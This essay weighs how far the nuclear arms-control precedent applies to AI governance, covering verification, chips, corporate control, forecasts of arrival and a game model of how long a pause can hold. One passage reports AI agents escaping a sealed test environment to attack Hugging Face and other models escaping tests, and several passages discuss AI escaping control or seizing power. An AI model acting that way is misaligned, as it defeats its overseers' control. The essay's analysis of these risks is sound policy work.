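Some of the sharpest critics of the nuclear precedent are nuclear specialists. In September 2026 Ankit Panda, who co-wrote *Trust, but P(verify)*, and Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, published an essay on the subject in *Foreign Affairs*; Minval Politika carries a Russian translation of the essay. They accept that AI and nuclear weapons are both powerful, hard to control, and useful for good and ill. But they think comparing the two makes the nuclear record look better than it was and hides differences that make AI harder to govern.

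### How much the nuclear system achieved

In 1963 Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. Admirers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty give it and its inspectors much of the credit, but Panda and LaRoche mostly credit other causes. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to drop early weapons programmes by offering protection and trade and threatening to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

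They also say that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme. This overstates the case, since Iraq's secret enrichment effort seems to have begun in 1981, the year of the Israeli strike, and it lasted a decade. Still, their general point weakens the second step of the argument from nuclear history, that late experts affected what happened. The experts had less influence if the outcome was mostly due to American pressure.

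Pressure works only if somebody has noticed the programme, though, and inspectors help with that. South Africa dismantled its six warheads for its own political reasons, but IAEA inspectors later checked its account. As with the ABM Treaty, experts were most useful once a government had its own reasons to change course.

### What can be counted

Fissile material is scarce and much easier for governments to track than the components of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the strongest version of this objection to the nuclear precedent. It describes the system around the IAEA as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but AI has no real equivalent.

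A trained model is essentially a large file of weights, the numbers set during training. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft the way it would reveal missing plutonium. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights when it publishes them.

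Algorithms also improve. Suppose that developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with half the computation. A training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need

10²⁶ / 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

in five years, well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, but far more slowly.

The usual proposal for monitoring AI development is to count chips and data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and Nvidia dominates the chips' design. The uranium supply was never this concentrated. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the most advanced AI development.

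AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already taken Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and that freely available models may soon be good enough for most purposes. The chip argument is therefore fairly strong for the largest training runs over the next few years, but weak for models that already exist. Anyone who relies on the chip bottleneck should say how long they expect it to last, given how badly General Groves misjudged the control of uranium ore.

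Inspectors who gained access to a model would still struggle to judge it. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

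### Daley's warning about better monitoring

Daley's worry about secrets is part of a broader claim that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Under the agreement he considers, companies keep tamper-evident records of large training runs. A joint secretariat compares the records with lists of chips and asks for a visit if something doesn't match.

Attempts to verify an AI agreement could drive two governments further apart even if everyone acts reasonably. Suppose the agreement's secretariat receives hourly power readings from a data centre, and new software can detect from them whether anybody is training a model. A rival government may be able to use the same software to work out how large the model is, or when its developer changed methods. The company therefore offers daily totals instead, which protect its secrets but could hide a small undeclared training run.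 Opponents of the agreement then demand visits, which would reveal even more.

Seismology made it easier to negotiate nuclear inspections. When Project Vela's researchers lowered their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes, the United States could ask for fewer inspections, and the Soviet Union did not have to reveal anything more. Daley gives reasons to expect technical research to help less with AI. He hasn't shown that the verification problem is insoluble, though, and privacy-preserving chips might still solve it.

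He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". AI researchers can use what arms control scholars have learned about how much access governments will tolerate and how much doubt they will accept. But some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and countries may not accept either in an AI race that one of them might win permanently.

### Who builds it

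Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company who decides to release a model. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The company head answers mainly to investors. Nuclear states also guard every weapon, while AI companies make money by spreading their products quickly. The companies have, however, restricted or delayed a few releases.

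RAND could influence bomber plans by briefing one air force, but an expert with a good idea about AI may have to convince several competing companies before any government takes an interest. A company that agrees may lose business to one that doesn't.

The US government had held a legal monopoly on nuclear technology since 1946 and gave up part of it in 1954. de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2025) describe how the Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private firms to commercialise the technology under a single federal regulator. With AI, the government would have to take control from companies that already have it and have the money to resist.

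Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take control of AI. He argues that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies because they will not share their monopoly on force. He sees signs of this in American efforts to limit the most capable models to trusted partners and in the growing role of intelligence agencies. If he is right, the companies' independence may be temporary. He also fears that the state could gain dangerously concentrated power, so experts would be needed to restrain governments as well as companies.

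In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. If so, the people needed first might have more in common with reactor regulators than with the negotiators of the ABM Treaty.

### Breadth of use

AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology. A nuclear warhead has one use, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, while companies can apply AI in almost any industry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by Perry World House and RAND, presents this breadth as the main obstacle to governing AI. The contributors mostly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence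 (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at a wide range of important tasks.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses overlap so closely that monitoring one means monitoring the other, and a government would therefore have to expose both military and economic secrets. An inspector who finds a missile silo knows what it is for, but one who finds an AI model that is good at spotting software flaws can't tell whether its owner plans to repair them or exploit them.

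Vaynman and Volpe would make military AI systems recognisable as military rather than try to control AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. The plan is ingenious, but armies often have good reasons to hide what a system is for. The plan would also do little about a civilian model that was dangerous in itself.

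AI Frontiers proposes dropping nuclear governance as a model altogether and relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. These bodies already employ experts and can act without a new treaty. They are less suited to dangers that aren't specific to one industry, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control.

### Arrival without a Hiroshima

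The world learned in a single day, from the bombing of Hiroshima, that the atomic bomb existed and what it could do. AI's closest equivalent is probably the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says reached 100 million users within months. It caused excitement and some worry, but no comparable destruction. The arrival of AGI would be no easier to date, because there is no single agreed definition of it, as the host of RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) notes. Her guest Karl Mueller warns against assuming that the first country to cross some AGI threshold will inevitably dominate the world.

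In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported models escaping from tests. Panda and LaRoche say that such reports alarmed Washington, but they doubt that the incidents can sustain support for long-term oversight. The incidents did no large-scale damage, and most people never encounter anything like them.

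In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company wrote an early assessment of AI risk for the American government, tell Shapira that they expect a real disaster to change this. In their example, a month-long blackout kills two million people, and Trump asks Xi to stop AI development in China. The United States would then have no reliable way to check whether China had stopped. An expert who had spent the previous ten years working on verification would be extremely useful then, whether or not anybody thought AI had already arrived.

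Governments may regulate AI without a disaster happening first. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But he ranks AI only about fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash in the November elections, and Trump could veto a bill. The support found in the poll is probably weaker than the fear that put international control of nuclear weapons on the agenda in 1945.

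This makes "before" and "after" unreliable terms in the three-step argument. If AI arrives over twenty years, an expert who finishes training halfway through is late for some decisions and early for others, as the deterrence theorists were.

It would be clearer to ask which decisions will still be open when a project finishes. Suppose a ten-year project could help with four equally important decisions, which governments will make 3, 8, 12 and 20 years from now. It would finish too late for the first two, so it would keep half its value. This estimate doesn't require a date for AI's arrival, which would matter only if AI's arrival closed the remaining decisions.

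The argument is also harder to refute without a date. Its supporters can always say the decisive moment is still to come, and its opponents can say it has passed. Both should have to name the decisions they mean. Fist and colleagues do something like this for AI systems that carry out AI research. They want the government to decide in advance what level of automation would pose severe risks, so that it knows when to push companies towards safer work. The preparation then has to happen before automation reaches that level, whatever else AI can do by then.

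The Perry World House and RAND papers disagree about which period is the most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is a long period before AGI when governments can't judge what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. The imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s is an example of the misjudgment that worries her. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because competitors cut corners. Mueller adds that a state could attack merely because it believes a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike.

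James Fearon is more reassuring about war between great powers. He doubts that AGI would enable a reliable first strike or a perfect defence, since nobody could test either properly and the other side could use decoys or hide its weapons. If he is right, nuclear deterrence would survive, and experts on it would remain useful for longer. Kreps's argument implies that the most important experts are needed before there is any system that people would agree to call AGI.

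### Agreement on the danger

After August 1945 nobody could seriously doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable catastrophe. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* calls the comparison with nuclear war misleadingly simple and prefers one with nuclear winter. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, though neither of its authors claims to be an expert on AI.

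Everybody agreed about the blast from a nuclear weapon, but this settled few of the questions that arms control experts worked on. Scientists argued about fallout, hidden tests and whether a missile defence made war more likely. Nuclear winter, a theory first published in 1983, held that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, chill the continents and ruin harvests. Scientists argued for years about how bad it would be, and nobody could test it by experiment.

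There is some common ground about AI as well. The sceptics at Breakthrough Journal accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with it, even if the software never acts on its own. That danger is enough to justify security rules and tests for dangerous abilities, but probably not an international limit on training, which would be expensive and whose supporters mostly cite risks that the sceptics reject.

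### What the analogy is still good for

Fujimoto and Benz admit that the nuclear analogy is imperfect but give three reasons for using it: the stakes are similar, the nuclear record is the longest of hostile superpowers building systems to check on each other, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The second reason is the strongest because it holds whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as the bomb.

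Other writers use the nuclear comparison more freely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that states now need a strategy for AI just as they once needed one for nuclear weapons. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel, because several powerful new technologies arrived together and made governments rethink their security. This Cold War comparison depends less on any similarity between AI and a bomb.

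Even if nobody copies a precedent, it can serve as a warning or show that an option is less far-fetched than it seems. Hatz concludes this too. An article in War on the Rocks criticizes much of the analogy but keeps the lesson that one person should not hold so much power. Panda and James McKeon think nuclear history does help with verification. They warn, for instance, that uncertainty about a rival's abilities encourages governments to plan for the worst.

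### Which differences weaken a precedent about timing

Most of these critics are asking whether AI needs its own IAEA or Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three-step argument is about when experts can be useful, which changes the order of importance of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The ratings below are judgements, and the middle three are close.

| Difference | As an objection to copying a nuclear treaty | As an objection to the precedent about timing |
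|---|---|---|
| Gradual arrival, with no public shock | Moderate | Strong |
| Little that inspectors can count | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Companies build it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Experts dispute the danger | Moderate | Moderate |
| Breadth of use | Strong | Weak |

AI's gradual arrival is the difference that most weakens the nuclear precedent, because the shock of 1945 helped create the experts. Brodie stopped studying sea power within days of Hiroshima, and governments soon funded people like him. AI might never produce such a clear signal, or might produce it only after the most important decisions have been made. But AI governance already employs hundreds of people without such a signal, so this objection is less serious than it would have been ten years ago.

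Counting is nearly as serious a problem. IAEA inspectors took until the 1970s to learn how to check a whole country, but the plutonium was still there to be measured. The best method for inspecting AI depends on the chip bottleneck, and if that disappears while inspectors are still learning, the method may no longer work.

A company can release a model in a day, and once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model. An expert who arrives a year later is too late to influence that decision. But if governments take more control, as Leicht expects, they will need people who understand both AI and government, many of whom could be in training now.

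Disagreement about how dangerous AI is delays the demand for experts. It may also give experts time, because governments that aren't convinced of the danger haven't yet chosen a policy. However, companies will keep building AI in the meantime.

AI has so many uses that it is hard to write one treaty for all of them, but this hardly affects the argument about timing. Hospitals, armies, banks and grid operators will adopt AI at different speeds, and each will face its own decisions about how to control it. Someone who finishes training too late to influence the first of these decisions could still be early for the others.

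## Whether the precedent supports training experts for the period after advanced AI arrives

A student who starts a five-year doctorate on AI verification now will finish in late 2031, and transformative AI may have arrived by then. The nuclear precedent gives the student a reason to start anyway, because the people who worked out arms control also finished late and still found important work to do. For this reason to carry over to AI, four premises have to be true:

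1. Some important choices stay open after transformative AI arrives.
2. They stay open long enough for people to finish their training.
3. Human experts can still influence those choices.
4. People who start training before arrival do better than people who start at arrival.

Training that finishes after advanced AI arrives is wasted if every important choice has been settled by then, or if nobody needs human advice anymore. If starting early has no advantage, the student should do something more urgent first and train afterwards.

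### Forecasts of arrival

Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive partly because they have different events in mind. Ord's essay for Forethought contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Ord described his own forecast in more detail in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave his forecast in Wiblin's interview *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025).

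| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | AI comparable to a country full of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to over 100 years |
| Ball, 2025 | Superintelligence | 80–90% likely within 20 years |
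| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Ord defines advanced AI as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. Even with this demanding definition, he can't rule out its arrival within nine months.

It is just as hard to predict how fast events will move once AI gets close to this level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quotes forecasts of the time between AI that automates programming for machine learning and AI that beats human scientists in every field. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so governments might have less than a year to react or more than a decade.

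### A simple model of useful years

Suppose AI arrives *T* years from now, the choices that matter stay open for *W* years after that, and training takes *L* years. A person who starts now then has

*T* + *W* − *L*

useful years, or none if the result is negative. All the values below are invented. Take somebody who expects AI in two years and needs five years of training. If the choices stay open for one year, the result is

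2 + 1 − 5 = −2,

so the training is useless. If they stay open for ten years, it is

2 + 10 − 5 = 7.

The expected number of useful years is 3.5 if the two cases are equally likely, and 1.4 if the ten-year window has only a 20% chance.

The useful years from training should be calculated for each possible window before averaging. If there is a 20% chance of a ten-year window and an 80% chance of a one-year window, the training has a one in five chance of providing seven useful years (2 + 10 − 5). Averaging the windows first gives 2.8 years, which makes the training look worthless because 2 + 2.8 − 5 is slightly below zero.

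The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the first example | One-year window | Ten-year window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*T* = 2, *L* = 5, even odds) | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Training takes 2 years | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| AI arrives in 5 years | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| AI arrives in 12 years | 8 | 17 | 12.5 |
| 10% chance of the long window | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 90% chance of the long window | 0 | 7 | 6.3 |

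If AI arrives in two years, the chance of a long window matters most, because raising it from 10% to 90% multiplies the average number of useful years by nine. If AI arrives in twelve years, which is Ord's median, a person gets eight useful years even with the short window. The nuclear precedent is therefore needed mainly by people who expect AI soon, because their case for long training depends on choices staying open after AI arrives.

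For nuclear weapons *T* was effectively zero, since hardly anybody had prepared, and arms control theory took about fifteen years to mature. International control was a live choice for less than two years after Hiroshima, and Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb after four and a half, so the theorists had no useful years for either. Hatz reports a more generous estimate, that radical proposals got a serious hearing until 1951, but that was still far too early for the theorists. The choice about missile defences stayed open until 1972, which gave them

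0 + 27 − 15 = 12

years. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, they would have had two.

The nuclear record therefore includes both short and long windows. It shows that a long window can follow the arrival of a frightening technology, but not how likely one is for AI.

### An early lead or a loss of control

Experts might have almost no time to use their training after advanced AI arrives. If AI systems permanently escape human control, governments will have no use for inspectors. A company or government might also gain a lead that nobody can challenge. Ord told Wiblin that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to speed up AI research sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could end up effectively many years ahead.

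The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe a related danger that could come earlier, in which people who already hold some power use moderately advanced AI to seize complete control of a country or a company. A more capable AI built later would not reverse this, because they would control it too.

Nuclear history is somewhat reassuring about the risk that one AI developer gains a lasting lead, but not about the risk of losing control of AI. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and its lead in fusion weapons was between one and three years, depending on which Soviet test we count. Ord (2022) estimates that key ideas from the Manhattan Project leaked between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. By common estimates, spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If AI companies leak as badly, the leader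 will have trouble staying far ahead.

The leaks make a permanent lead less likely, but Ord uses them to argue that research on safety and control has to proceed alongside everything else. Some people have proposed making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it just before it becomes generally intelligent. Ord says that with rivals only months behind, the leader would have almost no time left for this.

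Slow adoption could also keep choices open. In the interview, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks the contacts and experience needed to run Apple. He guesses that the gap between raw intelligence and senior-level competence could last from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Ball makes a similar point about physical industry, where firms replace equipment slowly and new infrastructure takes decades to build.

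This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change overnight. It is less reassuring about the danger of losing control of AI, because a system that can break into computers could do harm without ten years of management experience. Ord defines the arrival of AI as the point when it becomes capable of taking over the world, and he calls that date the deadline for alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Expertise that matures later can help with many things, but probably not with meeting that deadline.

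### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

Even if two governments agree to pause AI development, they may have little time to make the pause secure. Gan, an economist, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their stocks of chips keep growing, and computing power doubles every six months. A country that secretly restarts late in the pause has more chips than one that restarts early, so it needs less time to catch up.

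At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to reach the leader's level. This is longer than its six-month lag because it progresses mostly by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. After a year of honest compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover a secret restart and respond, even though neither country has advanced.

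Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep to the agreement. In his example each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. With *p* as the chance of being caught, cheating is worth

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*),

which equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32%. A one in three chance of exposure is thus enough to remove the temptation.

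Let inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and let *w* be the number of months available for a response. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The shortest window that works is therefore

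*w* = 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either side.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
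| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to respond after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

(At half the cost, the limit comes from the planned length of the pause. After month 31.8 the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.)

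Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and does not offer these dates as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The results also change a lot with the assumed danger. In one version, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not believable at first, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At the level of monitoring that just deters cheating, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two-thirds of the time, a risk many governments would not accept.

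The general idea is more robust than the dates, because the response time shrinks in every version that starts with any. But it depends on chips continuing to accumulate. An agreement that also limited chip production could slow or stop the decline in response time, and Ord suggests extending restrictions to the few companies that make the essential manufacturing equipment.

If this is roughly right, someone who starts five years of training when a pause begins will finish long after the pause has become unstable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenarios Gan uses, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, with an agreement from 2029 to avoid a race. On Gan's main assumptions, a pause that long would fail well before its planned end unless monitoring became cheaper or the terms of the pause improved.

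But halving the cost of monitoring lengthens the window *W* by almost thirteen months. Experts can make inspections cheaper in time only if they began years earlier. *W* therefore depends partly on training that people have already finished, and a few early experts could preserve options for others who are still learning.

### Keeping up with AI

Many people in AI safety think long training is a poor bet because AI is moving too quickly. One version of this view is that recruiting undergraduates will not matter at all if AI as capable as people is five years away, because they will not have done anything important by then. This follows if useful work has to be done before such AI arrives, which means setting *W* at zero in the model. Anyone who thinks some choices will stay open after it arrives should put a higher value on recruiting those undergraduates.

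A less extreme objection is that the students will learn the wrong things. Ball told Wiblin that nobody yet knows whether future systems will learn on the job by holding more text in context or by changing their own weights. He thinks the two would need completely different approaches to governance. A student could spend years on a method for checking today's systems and find that it no longer works. In the nuclear case, general skills such as reading seismograms stayed useful much longer than plans for stopping bombers, so students of AI would be wise to favor general skills.

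Byrnes (2023) argues in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that late effort cannot replace early work. He expects some safety work to be possible only at the end, when researchers will have dangerous systems in front of them and know things about AI that nobody can know now. But they will also be under severe time pressure, and some kinds of progress, such as sorting out confused concepts, testing tools and persuading sceptics, take years however many people work on them. An organisation that suddenly hires hundreds of people will also have to accept some who know little about the subject, and people who trained early can teach them.

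Byrnes writes mainly about technical research, but most of these delays affect governance at least as much, because inspection experts must persuade governments as well as colleagues. He admits that the endgame may already have begun. If it has, much of the advantage of starting early is gone, and people who are already trained should probably work on urgent problems instead of teaching.

Ord still supports some people taking the slower route. He accepts that the risk of AI arriving first could halve the expected value of a five-year project, but he told Wiblin that a large enough impact outweighs this. A project with ten times the impact of a quick one is still five times as good after losing half. He agrees that quick work is more concrete and helps while society is least prepared. He also warns against giving too much weight to regret, since someone whose doctorate becomes pointless in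 its third year will feel foolish but may still have made a good decision.

Taking an immediate job instead of studying for five years usually still has some long-term value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that work aimed at the next few years also builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. It also cautions that some of the work meant for that slower scenario would suffer if it were postponed. So a year spent on an urgent project can count as training, but it is unlikely to cover everything that a long programme would.

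### If AI does the experts' work

Human experts could become unnecessary even if the choices stay open. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked all the output himself. RAND had teams of analysts for calculations of this kind. If AI can soon do that final check too, a person who trains for five years to build such models may find no demand for that skill.

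Analysis is only part of an expert's job. A Chinese official has little reason to rely on an American AI model's finding that an American data centre has complied with a treaty, however accurate the model is. The official will want to question somebody or have Chinese specialists look at the evidence. Scientists on both sides of the Cold War were useful partly because their own governments trusted them to judge a rival's claims.

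AI might eventually help with this problem too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that exchange secrets, report only the final agreement and forget the rest. An inspection system could similarly reveal only whether a company had kept the rules. But before either government let such a system see its secrets, its own trusted experts would have to confirm that the system contained no hidden instructions. The experts would do a different job, and perhaps fewer of them would be needed.

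Institutions also take time to build, whether people or AI systems do the staff work. The IAEA spent its first years waiting for governments to agree on what inspectors could do, and faster analysis would not have helped much. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up the negotiation of every treaty. If people remain in charge, their decisions will depend on what they already understand. A minister who has never thought about AI verification may not recognise good advice from an AI system, or may prefer a loyal adviser.

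Ball has seen from inside the American government how slowly it adopts AI. Officials worry that freedom-of-information laws could make their questions to a chatbot public, and agencies that have cut staff often can't move the saved salaries into the technology budget that pays for AI. He says many young officials use AI through personal accounts instead. While working on the AI Action Plan, he used AI to list the legal powers available on an issue, but not to choose the policies. Governments may therefore keep relying on human specialists well after AI could do much of their work. That would help the specialists' careers, but slow adoption could also leave governments far behind the companies they are supposed to oversee.

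The arguments from trust and institutions support training negotiators, inspectors and officials more strongly than training people who will mostly write papers. The work of the resident scholars at Wallsten's proposed institute looks more likely to be automated than the work of inspectors, unless the scholars also spend time in government.

### Starting now or waiting

Ball thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years, but he opposes most early regulation. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what people can do later. A legislature might write rules against AI that escapes control when the real problem turns out to be a few enormously powerful companies. It might also damage the free distribution of AI models just when that is needed as a counterweight. Ball opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024 but supported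 its successor the following year, after new reasoning models impressed him.

He makes exceptions for well-defined threats and for measures that would help in almost any future. These include security against biological and computer attacks, rules that make companies publish their safety practices, and protection for whistleblowers.

His argument is mainly about binding rules and is much weaker against training. If we don't know enough to regulate well, it makes sense to have more people learning, and a trained person can change their mind more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Some of the danger remains, because a profession can become attached to the problem it was trained for. RAND's analysts, who had learned to worry about a surprise attack on American bombers, were quick to believe in a missile gap that did not exist.

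MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, years of searching for drugs by hand will add little. They also see limited value in preparing now for technologies that will probably come late, such as advanced nanotechnology, though they would still like a few people to learn about them. They would not wait when a problem arises before AI can help solve it, an opportunity closes early, or preparation takes years.

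One of their examples of a closing opportunity is a deal between the United States and China. Before either country knows who will win the race to superintelligence, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share. For this deal *W* is zero, so only people who finish training before AI arrives can help negotiate it.

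When the window is longer, someone who waits until AI arrives to start training still has *W* − *L* useful years. With a ten-year window and five years of training, that is five years, compared with seven for someone who starts two years before arrival. The advantage of starting early is only *T*, the time until arrival, so it is smaller if AI arrives sooner. Someone who waits can also do urgent work in the meantime and then study the systems that actually exist.

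But the two extra years may matter more than the later ones, because governments may make the biggest decisions first. If the value of influencing decisions falls by a quarter each year, the person who starts now would be trained in time for about 39% of the total value, and the person who waits for about 19%. If the choices stay open for four years, the person who starts now would have one useful year, while the person who waits would finish training too late to influence them.

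The argument for starting training now is therefore weaker than the argument for having trained experts available, at least for an individual student who expects advanced AI very soon. It is stronger for teachers, because thousands of people might want to learn about AI governance after a shock, and most of them would need a teacher. It is also stronger for anyone working on problems that an entire agreement may depend on, such as the cost of monitoring.

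### Preparation that holds up in most scenarios

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares preparing for advanced AI to preparing for an eruption in a town near a volcano, where some experts expect one within a year and others in ten years or more. He says the town should plan an evacuation in case the volcano erupts soon and also start on earthworks to divert the lava. He does not think everyone has to prepare for both possibilities. In his view, people who can do something useful now should do it, and people with a rare chance to found an institution should not give it up because AI might come first.

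The table below rates several kinds of preparation in three cases: advanced AI arrives in two years with a one-year window, it arrives in two years with a ten-year window, or it arrives in twelve years or more. The ratings are judgements.

| Preparation | Soon, short window | Soon, long window | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rules and whistleblower protection | Useful | Useful | Useful |
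| Teaching AI to officials and arms controllers | Useful | Useful | Useful, but needs repeating |
| Contacts between experts in rival countries | Useful if they already exist | Very useful | Very useful |
| Cheaper monitoring methods | Useful only if nearly ready | Very useful | Useful, but needs updating |
| A five-year doctorate | Too late | Useful | Useful |
| An institute that needs ten years | Too late | Barely in time | Very useful |
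| Detailed rules for today's models | Perhaps useful | Soon out of date | Out of date |

Better public information and short courses do well throughout because they produce results quickly. Contacts between rival experts and cheaper monitoring take longer but would matter in any agreement. They also benefit from people who have thought about a problem for years. Ord's favourite example is that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually cut up nuclear bombers in the open, where the other side could see the pieces from above. He thinks this would have been unacceptable at first because it meant destroying weapons a country had already paid for. He suggests that the United States and China could one day destroy matching numbers of AI chips, and complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

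Universities and funders could also reduce the risk of long training by making it useful in stages. In the first example, a five-year course produced nothing if AI arrived in two years and the window lasted one. A student who can assist a regulator or a verification team after the first year has, for that work,

2 + 1 − 1 = 2

useful years even then. If the window turns out to be longer, the same student can finish the doctorate and go on to the harder work.
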